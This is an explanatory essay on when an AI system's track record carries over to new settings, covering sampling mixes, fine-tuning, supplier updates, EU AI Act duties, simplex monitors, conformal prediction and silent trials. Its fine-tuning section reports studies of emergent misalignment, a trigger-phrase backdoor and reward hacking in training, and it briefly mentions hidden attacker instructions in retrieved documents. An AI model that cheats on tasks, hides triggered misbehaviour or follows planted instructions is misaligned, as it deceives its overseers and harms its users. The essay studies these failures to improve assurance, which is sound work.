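| Polish vans at night in the rain | 3 | 63% |

The top row has plenty of data, but most of it comes from domestic cars in good light. The bottom row has the most relevant cases, but it is almost useless because there are only three. The arithmetic is correct in every row, so it can't help the company choose between the rows.

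Knowing how a system works can help predict whether its record will carry over. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, 2021) describes a sensor that uses a trained model to detect electric arcs in a switchboard. An engineer knows that the load and the connected equipment matter, because they affect what an arc looks like, and that the colour of the cabinet probably doesn't. An identical sensor in a switchboard with different loads may perform worse, and so may the original sensor as the components around it age.

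We cannot identify the features that matter from a record without failures, because there are no failures to compare with the successes. Underspecification makes choosing a class harder. If one copy of a model relies on the shapes of characters and another on their positions, different features matter for each, so a class that suits the first may be wrong for the second.

Sellers will usually prefer the broad class because it gives the most impressive number. A buyer should ask them to break the record down by whatever is most likely to differ at the new site. The broad class is probably reasonable if the failure rate hardly changes between groups; otherwise, the buyer should use the rate for the group that most resembles the new site.

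### How much survives a change in the mix?

Once the company has chosen its groups, the overall failure rate still depends on how often each group appears. The barrier fails for 4% of foreign plates and only 0.1% of domestic ones, so it fails much more often at the ferry terminal, where more plates are foreign, than at the office park, although the system is the same. Suppose a rival's system fails half as often on each kind of plate, but all its barriers so far are at ferry terminals.

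| | Office park, 2% foreign cars | Ferry terminal, 50% foreign cars |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 1 failure in 562 cars | 1 failure in 49 cars |
| Rival | 1 failure in 1,124 cars | 1 failure in 98 cars |

The first company advertises its office-park record of one failure in 562 cars, while the rival can advertise only one in 98. A buyer who compares these numbers will choose the first company, even though the rival's barrier is twice as reliable at either place.

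The remedy is to measure each group separately and calculate a new average weighted by the expected mix. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes re-weighting test results in this way when the test cases do not match the situations an AI system will encounter. This works well if every group has enough cases. With only 50 foreign cars in the record, a 4% failure rate would be based on two failures.

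For a record with no failures at all, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how far the bound on the failure probability has to rise when the mix changes. They were writing about nuclear protection systems. Let nᵢ be the number of clean tests in group i and pᵢ the share of that group in future use. At 95% confidence, the failure probability is at most about

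3 × the largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ

The formula holds because a clean record limits how much failure could have gone undetected across all the groups combined. In the worst case, all of it is in the group with the fewest tests relative to its future share. If the tests match the future mix, that ratio is the same for every group and the formula becomes 3/n, where n is the total number of tests.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five groups, which supports a failure probability of at most 0.1%. The smallest group has only 6 tests, or 0.2% of the total. If it turns out to make up 10.2% of real use, the bound rises 51-fold to 5.1%, as if there had been only 59 tests. (An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because the simple formula is too cautious when a group has few tests.)

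A fairly small number of extra tests can repair this weakness. With 300 more clean tests in the smallest group, the same change in the mix raises the bound only to about 0.22%. With 300 more clean tests in every group, 1,500 in all, the bound stays at 0.1% as long as no group's share grows by more than ten percentage points.

A long record can remain useful even after quite a large change in setting. If the barrier had opened for two million cars without a failure, 40,000 of them foreign, the bound on the failure rate at the ferry terminal would be 3 × 0.5 / 40,000, or one failure in about 27,000 cars. That is 25 times weaker than the bound at office parks, but probably good enough for a car park. Discarding the record because the terminal is "a different environment" would waste useful evidence. A summary of *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*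 makes the same criticism of how standards such as IEC 61508 treat earlier use.

The method assumes, however, that each group is as difficult in the new place as in the old one. Foreign plates at the terminal may be crusted with salt, just as the Thai patients' eyes were photographed in brighter rooms. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) allows for some of this doubt by combining the earlier record with engineers' confidence that a change in a system or its use has not made it less safe. The old evidence can then count for a lot, especially while there is little experience of the new conditions, but how much depends on the quality of the engineers' analysis.

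No formula can make up for a lack of tests on a group. If 1% of the plates at the terminal use an alphabet that the barrier has never been tested on, it may fail on all of them, so the bound cannot be lower than 1%. Every Ariane 5 flight would follow the faster trajectory, which no earlier flight had followed, so the bound for Ariane 5 is 100%. But an engineer would have calculated that figure only by treating the faster trajectory as a separate group, and an engineer who thought to do that would already have had good reason to test it.

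## What happens to the evidence when a proven model is adapted to a special use?

If the barrier does badly on foreign plates, the obvious remedy is to train its model on more of them. This would probably give the ferry terminal a better barrier, but the two million correct openings were made with the old model. *Tailoring*, which means changing or building a system for one particular setting, usually makes the system fit its new use better but leaves people knowing less about how it behaves.

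### Why organisations tailor

Organisations often have to adapt a proven model. A hospital's scanner may produce images unlike the ones the model learned from, a bank has to follow its own country's rules on refunds, and a laboratory that studies a rare disease may find that nobody sells what it needs. Heyn goes further and writes that a trained model cannot move to another context without new training and testing. New training is not always necessary, since Google's eye-screening model seems to have kept its accuracy in Thai clinics, but testing is, because nobody would have known this without it.

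Tailoring a model can greatly improve speech recognition in small languages. In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues at Meta trained a recogniser for more than 1,100 languages, largely on recordings of people reading the New Testament, and gave it a small set of extra weights for each language. On 54 languages in a common test, it made less than half as many word errors as Whisper, OpenAI's general speech recogniser, although it was trained on far less transcribed speech. The test used recordings of people reading sentences aloud, so a clinic that wants to transcribe patients would still have to test the recogniser on conversation and in a noisy waiting room. A newer general model may now be just as accurate.

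### Six ways to adapt a model

How much of the old evidence survives depends on what the developer changes.

| Change | Earlier evidence that mostly survives | What needs new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and thresholds | The model's scores on recorded cases | Missed cases and false alarms at the new setting, and how people respond to them |
| Instructions | The model's general abilities | Behaviour on the actual task, including when users try to talk the model out of its rules |
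| Added documents | The model's general abilities | Whether the search finds the right passage and the answer agrees with it |
| Tools | The quality of answers that need no tool | Which tool the model picks, what it does with it, and what happens when the tool fails |
| Further training | The record of the software around the model | All behaviour that matters, even if it has nothing to do with the new training |
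| New architecture (the network's basic design) | The test cases, and the libraries that do the arithmetic | Everything the model does |

A change of threshold is the easiest adaptation to assess. Suppose the barrier opens only when the model is at least 90% confident, and otherwise calls the attendant. If the company logged every confidence score with the correct plate, it can calculate what would have happened at 80% without trying that threshold at the barrier. If it logged only whether the barrier opened, it has to collect new data. The calculation also leaves out how people respond to the change. A hospital may calculate that a lower alert threshold would catch more patients, but its doctors may start to ignore the alerts.

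A language model's track record does not automatically carry over when the model is given new instructions, documents or tools. Its weights stay the same, but it receives all of these as input, and its earlier record came from other inputs. In the Princeton study, even a harmless rewording of the instructions cut the most accurate agent's success rate from 80% to about 72%.

When a model answers from retrieved documents, the search can fail as well as the model. If the search finds the right page for 90% of questions and the model answers 95% of those correctly, the assistant gets 85.5% of all questions right, plus any it answers correctly without the page. Supplying more pages doesn't necessarily help. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) cites earlier research in which models did worse when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long text. Retrieved documents may also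 be out of date or contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Labelling documents as untrusted reduces the risk from hidden instructions but doesn't remove it.

Giving a model tools changes the consequences of its failures. A chatbot that misunderstands a booking gives a wrong answer, but if it can also edit bookings, it may cancel the flight. Its record from before it had this tool contains no cancelled flights because it could not cancel any.

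The table ranks adaptations by how much of the evidence still applies, which does not always match how much they change the model's behaviour. A poorly written instruction can do more harm than careful further training.

### The same model in a different context

Bousetouane tried to measure how much a model's surroundings matter by keeping the model fixed and changing only its *context*, meaning the instructions, tool descriptions, reference material and safety rules it receives. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, handled customer support, health insurance claims and legal drafting. Each of the 300 evaluations was a 25-turn conversation in which the test software put the agent under pressure.

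The poor context had a vague role, little guidance on tools and few rules. The structured one added a clear role, well-described tools and reference documents. The hardened one added conditions for refusing, rules for passing a case to a person, and confirmation before risky actions.

| Average per evaluation | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical failures | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
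| Overall behaviour, out of 10 | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Safety, out of 10 | 3.15 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
| Tokens used | 1,014,000 | 1,119,000 | 1,139,000 |

Better structure cut critical failures by 68% and used only about 10% more tokens, and a company can make this change in an afternoon. Even with a model that has a good record, a company that gives vague instructions may get three times as many critical failures as one that takes more care.

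The extra safety rules did not help on these measures. Bousetouane suggests that they made the agents more cautious, so the agents may have completed fewer tasks. That could explain a lower overall score, but it would hardly explain more critical failures. The increase in critical failures may be due to chance. If Bousetouane divided the evaluations evenly among the three contexts, and failures were independent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

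The rest of the study also warrants caution. Bousetouane used a tool from his own company, and language models scored both the contexts and the behaviour, so they may have favoured tidy contexts in both sets of scores. He also reports that particular features of a context predict particular behaviour, such as better reference material going with fewer invented facts (a correlation of 0.63). But nearly all the features improved together between the poor and the structured context, so almost any pair of them would correlate. The study supports the claim that context matters a great deal, but it is much weaker evidence about which parts of the context affect behaviour.

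### What further training can change

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use it to teach a model the style of its discharge letters. The training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can also change how the model behaves on subjects the examples don't cover.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary, harmless collections of instructions and answers, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. For Meta's Llama 2, one such collection raised the rate from 0.3% to about 16%. A customer who tested only the task they had trained for would not have noticed this increase. The models are long obsolete and the figures are no guide to current ones, but the paper showed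 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data is harmless and the user means no harm.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), published in revised form in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the problem. They asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, it gave what the researchers call misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The *Nature* version reports rates of up to 50%, while an open model from Alibaba reached only about 5%.

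The researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour *emergent misalignment*. They found almost none of it in a model trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples asked for it to teach a security class. The effect therefore seems to come from the kind of assistant the examples imply, one that harms its users without telling them, rather than from the code itself.

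Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone who has to test an adapted model. They trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present, but did so less than 0.1% of the time without it. A short test would probably miss such rare misbehaviour, and more tests of the same kind would not help much, because the tester would have to know the phrase.

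Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI have since found part of the mechanism. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they compared models' internal activity before and after such training and found patterns that correspond to a kind of character. The pattern that most influenced the effect was one they describe as a toxic persona. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. This is encouraging, but developers can only use this fix if they notice the problem.

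In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved on some tasks where it acted as an agent. A company that adapts a model for use as an agent therefore can't rely on chat tests. The researchers found that it helped to prevent the cheating, to make the safety training more varied, or to tell the model during training that the shortcut was acceptable in that exercise. The last measure reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, presumably for the same reason that the security class made a difference in the earlier study.

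This doesn't mean that fine-tuning usually produces a malicious model. Betley and colleagues chose their examples to be harmful, and a hospital's discharge letters are not. But the letters may contain bad habits that nobody has noticed, and it is hard to predict from the examples what else a model will learn from them. The original model's record therefore can't establish that the fine-tuned model is reliable, even on subjects that the examples never mention.

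### When the supplier changes the model

Many organisations use *hosted* models, which run on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change any item listed in the table above. The customer may not find out which one changed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave an early demonstration in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They set the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems and counted how many answers would run unedited. The share fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version had started to put around its code. A person would hardly have noticed the marks, or might even have preferred them, but a customer's program that ran the answers directly would have stopped working.

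Whether an update is an improvement depends on what the customer has built around the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hypothetical hospital where four AI systems from different vendors pass information along. The first estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. The third monitors patients after the operation and uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. If more of them now count as low-risk, the third system will wait longer before it warns the nurses about them. The third system itself is unchanged, but it was tested with risk scores from before the recalibration.

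Suppliers often let customers stay on a dated snapshot of a model for a while. This keeps the evidence valid and gives the customer time to test the replacement, but only until the supplier retires the snapshot. A customer with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely, but without the supplier's later improvements, and must handle security itself.

### Who is responsible for the result?

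The EU's AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and offers it under their own name, from the *deployer*, who uses it at work. A deployer of a high-risk system mainly has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness, and keep the documentation for ten years.

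A company that tailors a system can move from the lighter role to the heavier one. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens in three cases:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- it makes a *substantial modification* to such a system, which remains high-risk
- it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

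A modification is substantial if it was not planned for in the first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) and either affects compliance or changes the purpose that was assessed. The law then treats the modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment. The 2026 amendments changed neither the three cases nor this definition.

Schnurr's examples show that the definition is easy to apply to extreme cases but difficult to apply to those in between. He wrote the examples for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

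| Change | Does it trigger the provider's duties? |
|---|---|
| A retailer takes a tool for ranking job applicants, uses it to judge staff for promotion, and adds attendance data and video analysis | Probably |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one | Depends on what the first assessment planned for |
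| A company builds a tool for ranking CVs on top of a general chat system | Yes, because the purpose is new |
| Personnel staff use a general chat assistant to summarise CVs | Unclear |

How much a change alters the model does not determine whether it legally counts as a substantial modification. Lowering a cut-off changes no weights but might still count as one, while complete retraining might not if the provider announced it in advance and the results stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their future changes as broadly as the assessor will accept. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples, and its guidelines were still in preparation when he wrote in June 2026.

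Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr applies here, a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. An engineer can tell fairly well which aspects are unaffected when the lamp above the barrier is replaced, but the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that nobody can tell this for a fine-tuned model without testing.

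The European Parliament and Council now require the first provider to give the company that takes over sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. This is an improvement, because knowledge of how a product fails is one of the most useful parts of its record and the part a buyer can least easily collect. However, the first provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The supplier of a general chat system can put such a sentence in its terms, and the company with the CV tool would then have to negotiate for the information. Separately, the Commission has until August 2027 to decide where it can relax some of these duties for AI in regulated products whose own laws already give equal protection.

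### The one-third guide

Other duties apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models that many of these systems contain. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

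Customers often don't know that figure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* gives the substitute as a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. Even a company above the threshold only has to document its own changes and new training data, according to the European Commission, which adds that the guidelines are not binding. The 2026 amendments did not change the articles on which the guidelines are based.

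Very few companies will come near the threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and a company fine-tunes it on 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the fine-tuning uses 10 million tokens. If computing power grows in proportion to the amount of text, the company would need 500,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

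The compute threshold is a reasonable way to spare small firms paperwork, but it should not be treated as a measure of how much a model has changed. Betley and colleagues changed how a model answered questions on unrelated subjects using only 6,000 short examples. A company can be far below the threshold and have no duty to provide documents about the model, even though most of the evidence that the original was safe no longer applies to the adapted version. If the company's system is high-risk, Article 25 applies regardless of the amount of computing power used.

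### A thin layer or a new system?

Many developers hope to avoid this difficulty by keeping their own additions small. They take a model that millions of people use, add a page of instructions and a few documents, and expect to keep most of the benefit of its track record. There are good reasons to do this. The supplier keeps repairing the underlying software, other customers run into many of the problems first, and a page of instructions is short enough for a colleague to check. In NASA's software, too, the modules that programmers reused unchanged had the fewest faults.

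The opposing view is that users only encounter the model and its adaptation together, and this combination has no track record. Bousetouane's figures support this view, since a few hundred tokens of context made the difference between about one critical failure per conversation and about four. The law also supports it, at least in name, by treating a substantially modified system as a new one.

The two sides are partly arguing about different evidence. When a thin layer is added to a proven model, the track record of the libraries and servers still applies, as does the general expectation that the model can read, reason and write. The failure rate does not carry over, because it applied only to particular inputs and instructions. The thinness of the layer is a poor guide to how much evidence is lost. That depends on how many of the system's answers the change can affect, and whether anyone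 can show that it affects no others.

A bank can sometimes keep relying on a chatbot's earlier record by limiting where its own changes apply. Suppose a supplier's chatbot has handled 12 million conversations without a failure, and the bank writes special instructions for card disputes, which make up 2% of its conversations. The bank tests the instructions on 300 disputes, and all go well. If every conversation includes the instructions, only those 300 tests are evidence about the new combination, and the failure probability could be as high as 1%. If a separate program sends disputes to the version with the instructions and everything else to the unchanged chatbot, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula for a changed mix gives an upper bound of 3 × 0.02 / 300, or one failure in 5,000 conversations.

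That is fifty times better for the same 300 tests. The improvement depends on the program sorting the conversations correctly, and on the bank's other customers asking much the same questions as the supplier's customers. If the bank fine-tunes the model for disputes instead, it can keep this advantage only by running the fine-tuned model as a separate copy. Otherwise the fine-tuned model will also handle the other 98% of conversations.

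## How can a specially tailored system be shown to be dependable?

A company that has adapted a model for one site has no record of its use there, but it can get evidence of dependability in other ways. Most of these cost money or make the system less useful, and none gives complete evidence. The cheapest is to limit the conditions in which the system may operate, because the company then only has to show that the system is dependable in those conditions.

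### Stating where the system may work

The barrier company might specify that its system is for cars moving at walking pace, above a set light level, with plates from twelve listed countries. A sensor can check the speed and the light. The list of countries is harder to enforce, because the model itself has to recognise that a plate is from an unlisted country, and it may read the plate as a domestic one. A condition such as "normal weather" would be useless, since no program can test for it.

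AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives the example of a program that ranks employees for promotion and may treat people unfairly if their files are incomplete. The program lists everyone with less information than average so that staff can fill the gaps. Taken literally, this rule could flag a large share of the workforce, and a fixed minimum amount of information would probably work better. But this kind of check is good because it only counts entries and does not depend on how the model works.

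Written limits also let a team check whether a system suits a new use before installing it. If the engineers of Ariane 4 had recorded the limit on horizontal velocity as a condition of use, the Ariane 5 team could have checked the new trajectory against it on paper.

Permitted conditions say nothing about how well the system works inside them. They also cover only the features that somebody thought to list.

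### A simple component in charge of a complex one

A barrier can stop and call the attendant when its novel part goes wrong, but a car at full speed still needs something to steer it. Engineers often use the *simplex* design, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI in engineering operations, credits to work by Sha in 2001. The design combines a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple, well-understood controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

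Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried this on a pendulum that has to balance upright at the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network normally keeps it up. The backup is a textbook formula that sets the motor voltage in proportion to how far the pendulum is from its target. For the monitor, the researchers estimated in advance from which states the formula can still recover. A state x consists of two angles and two speeds, and they approximated the recoverable states by

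xᵀPx < 1

where P is a table of sixteen numbers that sets the shape of the region. The left side is close to 0 when the pendulum is nearly balanced, and close to 1 when recovery is about to become doubtful. The monitor calculates it every two milliseconds. At 1 it hands control to the formula, and it lets the network back in only below 0.1, so that the two don't alternate constantly. In one test, a strong push drove the pendulum towards falling while the network was in charge. The monitor switched, the formula steadied the pendulum, and the network took over again.

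The monitor only checks whether the formula could still stabilize the pendulum, not whether the network's command is a good one. The design suits tailored systems because a company can retrain the network as often as it likes without redoing the argument about the formula. Nesti and colleagues also ran the two controllers in isolated parts of the same chip, so that a crash or an attack on the network's side would not disable the backup.

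The monitor can still be wrong. One very bad command could push the pendulum out of the recoverable region between two checks. The monitor would have to predict the next state to rule this out, but Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out, partly because computing time was short and partly because the problem never occurred in their experiments. The second reason is weak because it relies on a short track record. They also tested the edge of the region in simulation while varying the pendulum's properties by 5%. They found no unsafe state inside the region, but they acknowledge that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

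A bigger limitation is that the design needs a backup that works. A pendulum has one, and so does a driverless car that can brake to a stop. No simple formula can tell whether a model's summary of a patient's file is true, so the best available backup may be a doctor who reads the file. Where a working backup exists, the design is probably the most practical option for now. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it particularly because realistic systems with learned parts cannot yet be fully verified.

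### When two safeguards fail together

Suppose a model produces an unsafe output once in 1,000 times, and a checker misses one unsafe output in 100. It is tempting to multiply the two and promise one failure in 100,000. The correct formula is

P(unsafe output gets through) = P(unsafe output) × P(checker misses it, given that it is unsafe)

The second factor has to be the checker's miss rate on the unsafe outputs that this model produces in use. Developers usually have a miss rate measured on something else, such as a set of errors they planted. Using that rate gives the right answer only if the checker's misses are independent of the model's errors.

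A checker's failures are often not independent of the model's. If they were, a checker that misses 1% of unsafe outputs, paired with a model that produces one in 1,000, would let through one in 100,000. But suppose a fifth of the unsafe outputs occur when the camera lens is dirty, and the checker uses the same camera and misses half of those. If it still misses only 1% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%. About one output in 9,300 is then unsafe and gets through, nearly eleven times as many as if the failures were independent. If the checker misses everything that the model gets wrong, the rate stays at one in 1,000.

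*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that errors in learned components often occur together. A second copy of the model would help as little as Ariane 5's identical backup unit did. According to *GURU*, the nuclear industry's established defence is to use different designs. Even the pendulum's three parts all get the angles from the same two sensors.

Testing the model and the checker separately saves no work if the developer has to wait for real errors. To show that the checker misses fewer than 1% of unsafe outputs, the developer needs about 300 of them, all caught, and the model has to produce about 300,000 outputs to supply them. If nothing unsafe got through in those 300,000 outputs, that would already show that the combination fails less than once in 100,000, without multiplying the two failure rates. The developer saves work only by finding realistic errors faster, or by working out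 from the checker's design what it can catch, as with the pendulum.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can leave difficult cases to a person, but for that it needs a trustworthy sign that a case is difficult. *Conformal prediction* is a way to get one from almost any model. Instead of a single answer, it produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the steps, which for one character on a number plate would be:

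1. Collect 999 photographs that the model did not see in training, and record the right character for each.
2. Give each photograph a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right character. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Sort the scores. For an error target of 5%, take the 950th smallest as the threshold, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950.
4. For a new photograph, keep every character whose score would be at or below the threshold.

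If the threshold is 0.7, the system keeps every character with a probability of at least 30%. When the model gives 98% to an 8, the system keeps only the 8 and the barrier can act on it. When the model gives 55% to an 8 and 42% to a B, the system keeps both and the barrier calls the attendant.

The method works because the new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the other 999, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950. The set therefore has at least a 95% chance of containing the right character and, if no scores tie, at most a 95.1% chance. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce sets too large to be useful.

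The guarantee is an average over all cases, so at an office park where 2% of the plates are foreign, the system could get every foreign plate wrong and still meet it. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it meets. The 5% also applies to all cases, not just those the system decides alone. If the barrier passes 20% of the plates to the attendant, and the right character is always in the sets for those plates, all the errors fall in the other 80%, where the error rate is 6.25%.

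Conformal prediction has worked well on prostate biopsies. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, a model made 14 errors in 794 cancer diagnoses without the method and one error with it, though pathologists had to look at the 22% of cases that the system flagged as unreliable. For unusual kinds of tissue, errors fell from 25% to 2%, but the system flagged 80% of the cases. It is sensible to flag unusual tissue for review, but a hospital that sees mainly such tissue would save very little work.

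The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If they don't, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the guarantee no longer holds. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to recognise kidney disease with data from a hospital in India. The target was for the sets to contain the right answer for 90% of patients. They did so for 80% to 98% of the Indian patients, but for only 21% to 25% of 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

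This test was deliberately harsh. The disease was much rarer in Boston, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing there, so Eniolade filled them in with typical Indian values. More worryingly, one of the models was wrong for about three-quarters of the Boston patients but gave a single, definite answer for every one, so anyone who relied on its uncertainty to decide when to call a doctor would never have called one.

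A separate detector can raise an alarm when the data change. The biopsy researchers could detect a systematic difference with 49 samples from an unfamiliar scanner. But an alarm does not show how much harm the change has done. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The usual detectors fired for all eight, but the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell by less than 1% in some tasks and more than 70% in others.

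Statisticians can also give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) explains that this would restore the guarantee after a change in the mix of inputs if the weights were accurate. Reweighting cannot help when the right answer for the same input has changed, so somebody then has to label new cases.

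### Trials at the place of use

If a system has no track record, the most direct substitute is to collect a small one at the new site. In a *silent trial*, the system runs on real cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions don't see its output. The old process continues, and the researchers compare the results of the two afterwards.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-out data from the original collection, it had an AUC of 0.90. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, its AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The model marked all 523 kidneys as needing surgery. It therefore caught every kidney that did need it, and would have looked perfect in a report that gave only the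 share of cases caught.

The model did worse on the new images mainly because they were PNG files, while the training images were JPEGs. The team had first suspected the patients, who were younger than before and had more trouble on the right side, but correcting for age and side barely helped. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85. Because they had found this fix by looking at the trial data, they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 new kidneys, where the AUC reached 0.91. The first trial harmed nobody and revealed a problem that testing on the original images would have missed.

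A silent trial hides the system's output from doctors, so it can't show how they would act on it. They may ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a silent trial also cannot directly establish that a system saves pathologists time. There is no agreed way to run such a trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found widely varying terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance for health care.

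The next step is usually a *staged release*, in which a few users or sites get the system first. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages for a model that helps choose heart drugs: tests on old data, tests on data from other places and periods, a silent trial, a small study with doctors, a randomised trial, and monitoring after release. Doctors don't see the predictions until the fourth stage.

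Staging works better against common faults than against rare ones. If a service handles 100,000 cases a month and the first 1,000 go to the new system, a fault that affects one case in 200 will almost certainly show up, and it will cause about five failures instead of the 500 expected if the new system handled the whole month's cases. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing at that stage.

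Local validation also goes out of date, so the site has to repeat it. Retesting on a fixed set of old cases shows whether the model or the equipment has changed, but only newly labelled cases can show whether the patients, plates or customers have. New cases take more work because somebody has to determine the right answers each time.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A tailored system will need updates, and each of them could require a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers of medical devices to get certain changes approved in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can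 then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. Healthcare Dive reports that the plan may also provide for different changes at different hospitals, which makes it well suited to tailored systems.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has been updated, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* lists the conditions the new version had to meet. It had to reach the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

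These are good conditions, and much stricter than a supplier's promise that the new version is better. But a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer could foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a proposal to bring the same mechanism into EU device law, says that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee changes. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

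### Arguing that a system is safe

By now the company may have limits of use, a backup, a calibrated threshold and a trial report. A *safety case* connects them in a structured argument. It starts with a claim, such as "the bar will not injure cyclists", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A reader can then see that the claim about cyclists depends on a sensor test done in dry weather.

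The best-known method for machine learning is AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. Developers work through six stages, from defining the model's role in the system's safety, through requirements, data, training and verification, to deployment. At each stage they write down an argument and the evidence for it. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists many topics it must address, but does not set a number of test miles or a maximum failure rate. The IET guidance has ten "pillars" for the same purpose, including data, security and human factors, and warns that a safety case must also consider how they affect one another.

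The usual criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, has warned of this confirmation bias and recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft supports her argument. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. That record had made them less careful in their analysis.

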